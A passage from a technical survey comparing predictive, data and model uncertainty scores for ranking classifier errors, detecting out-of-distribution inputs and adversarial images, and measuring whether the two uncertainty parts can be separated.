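*Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (Mohan, Scaife and colleagues, 2022) sorts radio galaxies into two types by the shape of their jets. Type I galaxies are brightest near the centre because their jets break up early. The jets of type II galaxies reach much further and end in bright spots. The sampler is a variational Gaussian, and the labels come from astronomers. Even the largest labelled data sets have only around a thousand images, so we should expect a classifier to be uncertain.

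The test data include notes on how confident the human labellers were. Mohan and colleagues found that the variance of the sampled models' predictions for a galaxy correlates with this human uncertainty, which makes it useful for choosing doubtful galaxies to send to an astronomer. But by the usual definition, a galaxy that experts hesitate over is a case of data uncertainty, while the variance between sampled models is supposed to measure model uncertainty.

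The formula for local samplers suggests one reason for the correlation. With two classes, the variance is $s^2p^2(1-p)^2$, which is largest when the network's probability $p$ is near one half. If $p$ is near one half for the same galaxies that people find ambiguous, the variance will follow human doubt even if it contains no information beyond $p$. The correlation is therefore not evidence that model uncertainty would detect errors better than the maximum probability.

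The amount of disagreement also depended on how Mohan and colleagues trained the network. To get good predictions, they had to make the penalty for departing from the prior weaker than Bayes' rule prescribes, which concentrates the sampled models more tightly. Other researchers have also seen this "cold posterior effect". A cost function designed to tolerate a wrong model made no significant difference, and data augmentation improved the results without removing the effect.

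The researchers attribute this result to overly careful curation of the training set. If the curators removed ambiguous galaxies, the remaining labels are cleaner than the model assumes, and the standard posterior is too wide. The classifier would then be learning about uncertainty from a sample that lacks most of the uncertain cases. Calibration also depended on the prior, and was better with a sparse one. The researchers could remove 30% of the weights in the fully connected layers without a significant loss of performance, but pruning changed the calibration differently for the two types of galaxy, so an uncertainty threshold set before pruning may not suit both types afterwards.

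### Errors that an attacker causes

Model uncertainty ranked first in one experiment. Schweighofer and colleagues took images that one network classified correctly and altered them until the network misclassified them, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. They then tested how well each score separated the altered images from the originals.

The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once in the direction that increases the loss. It usually leaves the network's prediction uncertain, and the entropy of both the attacked network's prediction and the average prediction rose. Predictive uncertainty and data uncertainty detected these images better than the measures of model uncertainty did.

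The second attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps to make the network more confident in the wrong answer. The attacked network's entropy was lower than on the original images, so ranking by that entropy was worse than chance. The entropy of the networks' average prediction rose slightly. Measures of model uncertainty performed best on this attack. This makes sense because the attacker optimised the image against one network, and the other nine did not all give the wrong answer with the same confidence.

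The result depends on the attacker ignoring the rest of the ensemble. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results for attacks on the ensemble's average prediction, since altered images often fool other networks of the same type. This seems doubtful for the second attack because, as Smith and Gal pointed out, making the average prediction confident in a wrong class also forces model uncertainty down.

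They also tried treating unusually low entropy in the attacked network as the warning sign, and this detected the second attack best. They do not recommend it as a defence, because an attacker could keep the entropy of the altered image close to that of the original. None of these tests included the averaged prediction's maximum probability. The attacked network's maximum probability would presumably fail against the second attack for the same reason that high entropy did.

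### When the distance of an error matters

The experiments so far count every error the same. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) tests whether the uncertainty score should change with the loss. It computes several versions of predictive uncertainty, each matched to a loss function, and uses them to reject inputs under three task losses. The choice of version mattered most under the 0/1 loss, where the matching score is one minus the maximum probability. Rejecting by total (predictive) uncertainty also worked better than rejecting by the aleatoric or the epistemic (model) part alone. This result directly supports the theory and is evidence against using model uncertainty as an error score. According to the paper, the choice of version may hardly matter on data sets where only a few classes are ever plausible.

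Some labels are ordered, such as credit ratings or grades of disease. Mistaking a mild case for a severe one is usually more serious than mistaking it for a moderate one, but entropy doesn't depend on the order of the labels. If half the models give "mild" a probability of 1 and the other half give "moderate" a probability of 1, the model uncertainty is 0.693. It is also 0.693 if the other half give "severe" a probability of 1 instead.

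Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, propose scores that take the order into account. For $K$ grades there are $K-1$ places to cut the scale in two. At each cut one asks whether the label lies above it, computes the uncertainty of this yes-or-no question, and adds up the results:

$$U^{\mathrm{ord}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}U^{(\le k)}(x)$$

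The uncertainty at each cut can be measured by entropy or variance, and both split into a data part and a model part as before. With variance, the model part is 0.25 when the models disagree between mild and moderate, because they differ only at the first cut, and 0.5 when they disagree between mild and severe, because they differ at both cuts.

The experiments used 23 tabular data sets with 74 to 4,898 rows and 3 to 10 grades. The sampled models were ten gradient-boosted tree classifiers, each a long sequence of small decision trees in which every tree corrects the errors of those before it. Training each tree on a random half of the data made the ten models differ. The study used tenfold cross-validation to compare six formulas for each of predictive, data and model uncertainty. The formulas were entropy, variance, and versions of both that add up the values for a set of yes-or-no questions,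 either one per class or one per cut.

On the data sets with plotted curves, accuracy rose as the classifier rejected more inputs under each of the three kinds of uncertainty, and the three curves were "highly correlated". Model uncertainty therefore works as an error score for boosted trees as well as for neural networks, but again it has no visible advantage over predictive uncertainty. The six formulas did not include the maximum probability, which leaves open whether model uncertainty could beat it on such data.

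To compare the formulas numerically, Haas and Hüllermeier used the prediction-rejection ratio. They assume that an expert answers every rejected input correctly, and plot the remaining error rate against the share rejected. The ratio divides the improvement over a random order by the improvement that a perfect order would achieve. For plain misclassification this is the AUROC in another form. With accuracy $q$ and many inputs, the areas under the random and the perfect curves are $\frac12(1-q)$ and $\frac12(1-q)^2$, and the area for the score is the AUGRC from the previous section. Substituting its formula gives

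$$\frac{\frac12(1-q)-\text{AUGRC}}{\frac12(1-q)-\frac12(1-q)^2}=\frac{q(1-q)\big(\text{AUROC}-\frac12\big)}{\frac12\,q(1-q)}=2\,\text{AUROC}-1$$

They pooled the three kinds of uncertainty and found no significant difference between the six formulas when every error counted the same. When they instead measured the distance between the predicted and true grades, the three formulas that account for distance did significantly better than the other three. The variance version of the new score did best when they considered both measures together.

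The theory of matching scores to losses would predict this result. Suppose the averaged prediction is spread evenly over three grades. The chance of error is 2/3, and predicting the middle grade gives an expected distance of 2/3. If the prediction is split evenly between the lowest and highest grades, the chance of error falls to 1/2 but the expected distance rises to 1. The variance version gives these inputs total uncertainties of 0.44 and 0.5, so it ranks the second as riskier. That order is correct if the goal is to minimize distance, but counting only errors would reverse it.

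## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The theory that favours the maximum probability for ranking errors does not apply to detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because being OOD, unlike being misclassified, does not depend on the label the classifier predicts. Many researchers expect model uncertainty to do better at detecting OOD inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that the training data lacked, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when typed digits replace handwritten ones. Researchers also separate near out-of-distribution inputs, which resemble the training data, from far ones. For a classifier trained on the photographs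 in CIFAR-10, photographs of other classes in CIFAR-100 are near and the house numbers in SVHN are far.

### Why unfamiliar inputs should cause disagreement

The argument for model uncertainty has four steps:

1. The training data do not determine the right answer for inputs far from them.
2. Models that fit the training data equally well therefore behave differently on such inputs.
3. The differences appear in the models' class probabilities, so model uncertainty is high.
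4. On familiar inputs, the data force the models to agree. Model uncertainty is then low even if the input is ambiguous, while predictive uncertainty is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs.

All four steps hold for a very simple classifier, a table that sorts inputs into cells and counts the labels in each. If a cell holds $n$ labels, the posterior variance of a class probability $p_c$ is about $p_c(1-p_c)/n$. The variance approximation to mutual information then gives

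$$I(y;\theta)\approx\frac12\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n\,p_c}=\frac{C-1}{2n}$$

Label noise cancels out, so model uncertainty depends only on how much data the cell contains. With two classes and a flat prior, an empty cell's model uncertainty stays at 0.193 nats, no matter how much data the other cells receive.

Neural networks use the same parameters for every input, so training data in one region also change the predictions elsewhere. This lets them generalise, but it weakens the first two steps. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) claims only that mutual information "can remain large" at an OOD input. Malinin and Gales describe disagreement far from the data as an aim of Bayesian methods, and warn that with tens of millions of parameters it is hard to choose a prior and a sampling method that guarantee it.

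The second step fails when all the models ignore the same feature. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' because training had not required the network to distinguish them. A score based on distance between features had an AUROC of only 0.537. Other networks trained on the same three classes would not need to learn the difference either, so every member of an ensemble might well classify the dogs as cats.

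The third step can fail even when the models differ a lot. Suppose a classifier has one feature $x$ and one weight $w$, and gives the first class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. After training, the posterior for $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. At $x=2$, the model uncertainty is about 0.008 nats. At $x=10$, the values of $wx$ are spread five times as widely, but nearly all the sampled models give the first class a probability above 0.99. The model uncertainty is therefore lower, below 0.001 nats, even though this input is farther from the data. Toure and Stephens warn of similar overconfidence in networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind.

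The fourth step requires a sampler whose models agree on ambiguous familiar inputs, but models sampled near one solution may disagree on them. As the previous section showed, randomly perturbing one network tends to cause the most disagreement where its class probabilities are near one half, so a smeared digit from the training distribution may get the highest model uncertainty.

### Clean and ambiguous familiar inputs

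Predictive uncertainty can detect OOD inputs better than model uncertainty even when the four steps mostly hold. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out that predictive uncertainty is an upper bound on mutual information. Predictive uncertainty also rises with ambiguity, but they note that this problem often doesn't show up on standard benchmarks because the images contain little ambiguity.

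Model uncertainty never exceeds predictive uncertainty, which matters when familiar inputs have low predictive uncertainty. Suppose none of them has a predictive uncertainty above 0.1, and both scores use 0.1 as the threshold. Neither score then gives a false alarm, and predictive uncertainty detects every OOD input that model uncertainty detects. Model uncertainty can do better only with a lower threshold, which avoids false alarms only if its values on familiar inputs are well below 0.1.

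A hypothetical example shows how ambiguity changes the comparison. Suppose the sampled models confidently disagree on 80% of the OOD inputs and all give 0.5/0.5 on the other 20%. Also suppose that clean familiar inputs have low but positive predictive and model uncertainty, and that every model gives 0.5/0.5 on smeared familiar inputs.

| Familiar inputs | AUROC, predictive uncertainty | AUROC, model uncertainty |
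|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Half clean, half smeared | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With the smears included, model uncertainty detects OOD inputs better than predictive uncertainty only if the models disagree on more than two thirds of the OOD inputs. The presence of ambiguous familiar inputs therefore doesn't by itself make model uncertainty the better score.

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the MNIST digits. They used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. The entropy of a single network's prediction was low for clean digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be. But the clothing had entropies across the whole range, so entropy could not separate it from the digits. Different networks trained on the same digits could also give the same OOD image a low, intermediate or high entropy.

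If networks vary in this way, comparing several of them should help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five networks and a single input feature. The training data contain two ambiguous regions with a gap between them. All the networks' predictions had high entropy in the ambiguous regions, while in the gap some networks were confident and others were not. The ensemble's predictive uncertainty was high in both the ambiguous regions and the gap, but its mutual information was high only in the gap. The disagreement argument predicts this result, although the researchers designed the problem to show it.

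On ordinary benchmarks the advantage mostly disappeared. Mukhoti and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Predictive uncertainty, five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Model uncertainty, five networks | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

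Predictive uncertainty did better on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and model uncertainty did better on Tiny ImageNet, but the differences in AUROC were all below 0.01. Using five networks instead of one had a larger effect, raising the AUROC of the entropy by 0.017 to 0.033.

### The best possible detector

There is also an objection in principle to using either score. Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also gave the best ranking of errors, the best detector flags inputs with a high value of

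$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

Paplhám and colleagues point out that the density ratio does not depend on the labels or the loss function. In the earlier examples, the model split its probability between the classes "4" and "9" for both the smeared digit and the capital letter. If those classes are merged, the model gives both inputs a probability of 1 for the merged class. Predictive uncertainty and model uncertainty both fall to zero, even though the letter is as different from the training data as before. A classifier's uncertainty can therefore track the density ratio only if the labels happen to make it do so.

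In the classifier that counts labels in cells, for example, model uncertainty is inversely proportional to $n$, which is roughly proportional to $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ when the cells are of equal size. Ranking cells by model uncertainty therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the density ratio, provided the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the cells. If they are concentrated in some cells, the best ranking is different.

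Knowing $p_{\text{id}}$ exactly is not enough for the best OOD detection, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of OOD density to familiar density rises with $x$, so the best ranking is by $x$, with an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking inputs by low $p_{\text{id}}$ is the same as ranking them by $|x|$. This lowers the AUROC to 0.855, because it also flags very negative values of $x$, where OOD inputs are very rare.

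One can learn the ratio from examples of both kinds, for instance by training the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This method works only when one knows roughly what the OOD inputs will look like.

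### Does more data make model uncertainty useless?

Li and colleagues also object that as the training set grows, the posterior concentrates on one setting of the parameters, so model uncertainty tends to zero everywhere. Because OOD inputs still exist and the density ratio does not change, Li and colleagues conclude that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

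Mutual information shrinks as the training data grow, but this does not by itself make detection worse. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. In a regular model, mutual information eventually declines in the same proportion at every input, so the ranking stops changing. The ranking may still be poor, because it depends on how sensitive each prediction is to the parameters and not directly on where the data lie.

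Their experiment also scores inputs by the maximum probability of the averaged prediction, not by mutual information. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to three classes, with a Laplace approximation for the posterior. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single network. When the sampled models are nearly identical, their average is nearly identical to any one of them, so averaging no longer helps. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a ranking by mutual information.

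The objection is stronger for covariate shifts. Designers build image networks so that moving an object within the picture hardly changes the output, and training on augmented data makes networks less sensitive to other changes. Li and colleagues observe that a prediction unaffected by such changes cannot also signal them. A classifier that handles images from a new hospital well may give no sign that the hospital is new, and in many applications this is the better outcome.

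Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can therefore reduce its accuracy. Outlier exposure trains a network to give every class the same probability on a set of OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most semantic shifts but reduced accuracy on images with covariate shifts by more than 10%.

### Predictive uncertainty against model uncertainty

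Schweighofer and colleagues ran the widest comparison of the scores, using the same ensembles of ten networks as in their experiments on errors. They took each of four data sets in turn as the familiar data and used the other three and LSUN, a collection of scenes, as OOD inputs, for a total of 16 pairs. On average, predictive uncertainty and data uncertainty detected OOD inputs better than any measure of model uncertainty. A measure of model uncertainty came first on only one pair, which had Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data.

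An earlier version of their paper also tested samplers that stay near one solution. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, all versions of predictive and data uncertainty did about equally well. With dropout, predictive uncertainty again did best overall. Measures of model uncertainty did better on two dataset pairs, which used Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

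All three exceptions use Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data, the data set on which these classifiers were least accurate. Many of its images must therefore have high predictive uncertainty, which is when subtracting data uncertainty can help. Schweighofer and colleagues similarly suspect that data uncertainty does well overall because the benchmarks contain little label noise.

Toure and Stephens obtained the opposite result. They trained variational networks on two tasks, each with five random seeds. The first task used Fashion-MNIST images of clothing as familiar inputs and handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST as OOD inputs. The second used the hospital database MIMIC-III. The network predicted from 44 measurements whether adults in intensive care would die, and newborns were the OOD inputs.

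| Score | Clothing, then characters | Adults, then newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Summed variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Summed class scores | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The comparison doesn't include predictive uncertainty. The hospital task has only two classes, so predictive uncertainty ranks patients in the same order as the maximum probability if both are computed from the averaged prediction. Its AUROC would then also be 0.688. The AUROC for model uncertainty is 0.114 higher, a far larger gap than any in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

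The likely reason is again the familiar data. Nobody can predict deaths in intensive care with much confidence from 44 measurements. Only 8.6% of the patients died, and Toure and Stephens gave these cases extra weight in training, which pushes more predictions towards the middle. Many familiar patients would then have high predictive uncertainty. Clothing is ambiguous too, since shirts, coats and pullovers look alike in small grey pictures. Both networks also had only two hidden layers, and each network's predictions may vary more on strange inputs than those of a large image network would.

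The summed class scores, which approximate mutual information, did slightly better than exact mutual information, but the difference was not much larger than the variation between seeds. With a deep ensemble on the hospital task, their AUROCs were 0.753 and 0.752, respectively. The approximation error may have helped with the clothing images, because it grows when a few models differ sharply from the rest, which happened more often on the OOD images.

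Toure and Stephens also divided the average score on OOD inputs by the average on familiar ones. On the hospital task, the summed variances had the highest ratio, 1.71, but a lower AUROC than model uncertainty, whose ratio was 1.61. A few very large values can raise an average without improving the ranking of most inputs, so a high ratio is weak evidence of good detection.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* compares only measures of model (epistemic) uncertainty. Of the three it tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information, the log-loss version, detects OOD inputs best. This supports using mutual information if one has already decided to use model uncertainty, but it is not evidence against predictive uncertainty.

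### Near and far inputs

According to the evidence, model uncertainty does not do best on far OOD inputs, even though the training data constrain the models least there.

Schweighofer and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. At intermediate severities, measures of model uncertainty separated corrupted from clean images better than predictive or data uncertainty did. The earlier version of the paper describes the advantage for smaller shifts as large. At the highest severity, all three did about equally well. A possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that mild corruption disturbs each network differently before it makes the average prediction much less confident.

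In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026), a Dirichlet-output network classifies the nodes of a graph, here scientific papers linked by citations. The best score depended on how the researchers created the OOD nodes:

| OOD nodes | Predictive | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From classes left out of training | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.643 |
| Features altered with binary noise | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.616 |
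| Features altered with Gaussian noise | 0.975 | 0.942 | 0.994 |

Here model uncertainty did best on the easiest task, whereas on CIFAR-10-C its advantage was at intermediate severities. Together, these results give no simple rule based on distance. Inputs near the training distribution are harder for both scores to detect. In the results of Mukhoti and colleagues, for instance, predictive uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.977 on SVHN but 0.921 on CIFAR-100.

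Methods for obtaining the sampled models rank similarly on near and far OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic estimates detected OOD inputs. The correlation between the near and far rankings was 0.92 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 for networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. A method that does better than others on one kind of input will probably do so on the other, although its AUROC may be much lower on near inputs.

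### Measuring density in feature space

Instead of comparing models, one can ask whether an input's features resemble those of the training data. Feature-density scores do this with a single network. In the version by Mukhoti and colleagues, one trains the network as usual, records the features $z$ just before the last layer, and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class:

$$q(z)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

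Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of their features. Inputs with a low density $q(z)$ count as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance, a related score, measures how far the features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to a covariance shared by all classes.

The method fails if the network gives an OOD input the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. To reduce this risk, Mukhoti and colleagues use spectral normalisation in a network with residual connections. The aim is to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

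$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\le d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\le K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound stops the network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same features, and the upper bound stops small input changes from causing large feature changes.

On Dirty-MNIST, feature density separated clothing from digits in a residual network with spectral normalisation, but not in either of two older designs without these features. Unlike predictive uncertainty, it did not separate ambiguous digits from clean ones, so it did not flag ambiguous digits as unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.979 on SVHN, 0.913 on CIFAR-100 and 0.911 on Tiny ImageNet. These results are about as good as those of the ensemble of five, but need only one network and one pass.

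Results on ImageNet are less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on four networks, with three sets of OOD images. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which an ordinary detector cannot do because it has no OOD images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder sets. With features from a very large network trained on internet data, its AUROC was still below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of near OOD images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

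Most of the remaining error came from features that do not help with the task. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated a given OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 0.10 on average. But the best combinations for one OOD set made detection worse on others, and choosing them requires OOD examples. They also found that making the Gaussians fit the familiar features less well improved detection, as in the example of two normal distributions, where the most accurate model of the familiar data was not the best detector.

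Scores based on predicted probabilities instead worked poorly on the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks spread probability across several labels for these photographs, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Many OOD images also got confident predictions. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and found that more than 60% of OOD images were accepted too, on average across 14 networks and several scores, including entropy and the maximum probability.

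A language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another did even worse. Over 95% of the examples from one OOD data set passed, and over 92% from another, whereas a random score would let 95% pass. But the first data set uses the same three labels as the training data, so letting its examples pass may do little harm.

Li and colleagues normalised the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum probability, then added them. The combined score improved detection for some networks on photographs of textures, but it had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD.

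A newer benchmark in *probly* separates near from far OOD sets for a residual network trained on ImageNet and averages each result over three runs. The best methods included some that represent uncertainty as a distribution over predictions, as sampled models do, and some that represent it as a set of possible predictions. Evidential networks and posterior networks were among the worst, which is evidence against the view that they detect OOD inputs well despite any faults in their uncertainty estimates.

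### Rejecting errors and OOD inputs together

A deployed classifier usually receives both OOD inputs and familiar inputs that are hard to classify, and it has to select which ones to pass to a person. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best score for this combined task differs from the best score for detecting either kind of input alone.

The combined rule follows from Chow's rule. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the input is OOD, $e(x)$ the chance of error if it is familiar, and $c(x)$ the chance of error if it is OOD. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs are OOD, the classifier should accept its label when

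$$\big(1-r(x)\big)\,e(x)+r(x)\,c(x)\le\varepsilon,\qquad r(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

The rule needs the chance of error and the density ratio, and neither determines the other. Four invented inputs illustrate this, with $\varepsilon=0.2$:

| Input | $e$ | $r$ | $c$ | Expected error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "4" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | Accept |
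| Smeared digit | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 | Reject |
| Letter that every model takes for a "4" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | Reject |
| Clear "4" from an unfamiliar scanner | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Accept |

Predictive uncertainty would be the same for the letter as for the clear "4", so it would miss the letter. A density score would miss the smear and reject the digit from the unfamiliar scanner, which the classifier would probably get right. Model uncertainty would miss both the smear and the letter.

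If only one score can be used, predictive uncertainty is usually the better choice for this task. It does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, but this does no harm when both should go to a person. Model uncertainty does not flag the ambiguous inputs, many of which the classifier will get wrong. Predictive uncertainty could lose this advantage if OOD inputs are common and the familiar ones are hard to predict, as with the hospital patients.

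Tuning a score for one task often does little for another. The class scores of the severe grades helped Toure and Stephens with the retinal photographs. On the hospital task, however, using only the class score for death lowered the AUROC for detecting newborns from 0.815 to 0.740, because most of the change appeared in the score for survival. The scores by Haas and Hüllermeier that account for the order of grades were clearly better than the standard ones at detecting errors, but only competitive at detecting OOD inputs.

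The alternative is to keep two scores and apply them in turn. Mukhoti and colleagues use feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the entropy of the network's prediction to detect ambiguous ones. The density check should come first, because they define data uncertainty only for inputs that the training distribution could produce. Inputs that pass then go through a second check on entropy, or on maximum probability if the goal is to limit errors.

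Two scores also let people respond differently to the two problems. A smeared digit may need a better scan. Malinin and Gales point out that a run of unfamiliar inputs suggests the classifier needs training data from a new source. But the density threshold is hard to set, because the best value depends on $\pi$ and $p_{\text{ood}}$, and people who deploy a classifier rarely know either in advance.

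## Do the two parts carry different information in practice?

Data uncertainty and model uncertainty are both computed from the same sampled class probabilities, whereas feature density and entropy come from different calculations. If data and model uncertainty rank inputs in nearly the same order, using both to check an input adds little.

### Correlated estimates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look Into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reported an unexpected interaction between the two kinds of uncertainty when networks learn them. Mucsányi and colleagues studied the problem on a much larger scale. They reimplemented nineteen methods and trained eighteen of them on ImageNet for 50 epochs, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. The nineteenth was too unstable for ImageNet, so they repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 with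 all nineteen. They tuned each method on validation data and ran the best settings with five random seeds.

Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. For each of these methods, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two parts across the test images. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. The results were similar for a decomposition that uses Bregman divergences, a family of distances that includes squared distance and the KL divergence. Artificially adding model uncertainty to the data did not lower the correlations much.

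If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, they would rank about 21% of image pairs in opposite orders at a rank correlation of 0.78, and about 4% at 0.99. For unrelated scores, the share would be 50%.

Samplers that stay near one solution tend to produce high correlations between model uncertainty and data uncertainty. The analysis of error detection showed that, with two classes and noise of constant size, these samplers' model uncertainty ranks inputs in the same order as the network's maximum probability. Data uncertainty gives nearly the same order, so the rank correlation between the two would be close to 1.

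The choice of method made little difference to error detection either. Most methods had nearly the same AUROC for errors. Their accuracy on the images they did not reject, averaged over different shares of rejected images, also fell within a band of 0.03. Newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning each method's predictions into a score and reported the one that worked best. For detecting corrupted photographs, that score often did not measure disagreement. The best sampling method on this task was a shallow ensemble, which is one network with several output layers. When they scored it with the parts of the entropy formula instead, it did no better than an ordinary network.

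### How much of the correlation comes from the images?

The two estimates could also correlate because the true quantities do. ImageNet has fewer training images in regions where the images are ambiguous, so a classifier should have more model uncertainty there. To measure this, Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-ReaL, which has labels from several people for each image. They took the entropy of these labels as the true data uncertainty and correlated it with each method's estimate of model uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute the much higher correlations between the estimates to the decomposition formulas.

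This limit is probably too low, because errors in either measurement weaken a correlation. When Mucsányi and colleagues chose the best score for predicting the label entropies, almost all methods had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46. Model uncertainty's correlation of 0.45 is near the top of that range, which suggests that it follows human disagreement nearly as well as scores selected for that purpose. This supports the view that the estimates are redundant, but it does not establish how strongly the true quantities correlate.

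Mucsányi and colleagues also found that two scores from different methods had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The first, the Mahalanobis distance, detected mildly corrupted photographs best and was uncorrelated with human label entropy. The second, an ordinary network's uncertainty, was correlated with label entropy.

A low correlation between two scores is little evidence that both are informative, since random numbers are also uncorrelated with any score. This pair is more interesting because each score is useful for a different task. However, the Mahalanobis method was trained on the same kinds of corruption, at the same severity, as the test data, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The result shows that it is possible to get two separate signals when one knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

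### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

An experiment that changes only one kind of uncertainty can help distinguish a faulty formula from a correlation in the data. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) designed two such experiments in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*.

| Change | Data uncertainty should | Model uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
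| Less training data | Stay the same | Rise |
| More label noise | Rise | Stay the same |

De Jong and colleagues point out that checking only the two cases where uncertainty should rise is not enough, because predictive uncertainty rises in both experiments even though it does not separate the two parts.

The first experiment varied the share of the data used to train the classifiers from 1% to 100%. The second varied the share of shuffled labels from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The experiments used two image data sets, one of wines and one of brain signals, with four ways of sampling models and five repetitions. The classifier's loss of accuracy served as a measure of how much the true uncertainty had changed.

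Their summary measure is the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE). Let $r$ be the correlation between an estimate and the error rate as either label noise or training set size changes. Then

$$\text{UDE}=\tfrac14\Big(|r_{\text{data, noise}}-1|+|r_{\text{model, size}}-1|+|r_{\text{data, size}}|+|r_{\text{model, noise}}|\Big)$$

Perfect separation gives a UDE of 0. Using predictive uncertainty for both parts would give 0.5 if it followed the error rate perfectly. Two scores uncorrelated with the error rate would also give 0.5.

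With the entropy formula, the average UDE over the four data sets was 0.363 for Flipout (a variational method), 0.434 for deep ensembles, and about 0.46 for both dropout and a variant that drops individual weights. These values are only moderately better than no separation. De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method, although Flipout has the lower average. An alternative formula, in which the network predicts a variance for the scores that go into the softmax, did worse, with averages from 0.507 to 0.729.

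The main failure was in data uncertainty, which usually rose as the training set grew. Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller sets to avoid underfitting. A network that goes through 500 images many times can end up assigning nearly all the probability to one label for each image, while a network trained too briefly still spreads it across several labels.

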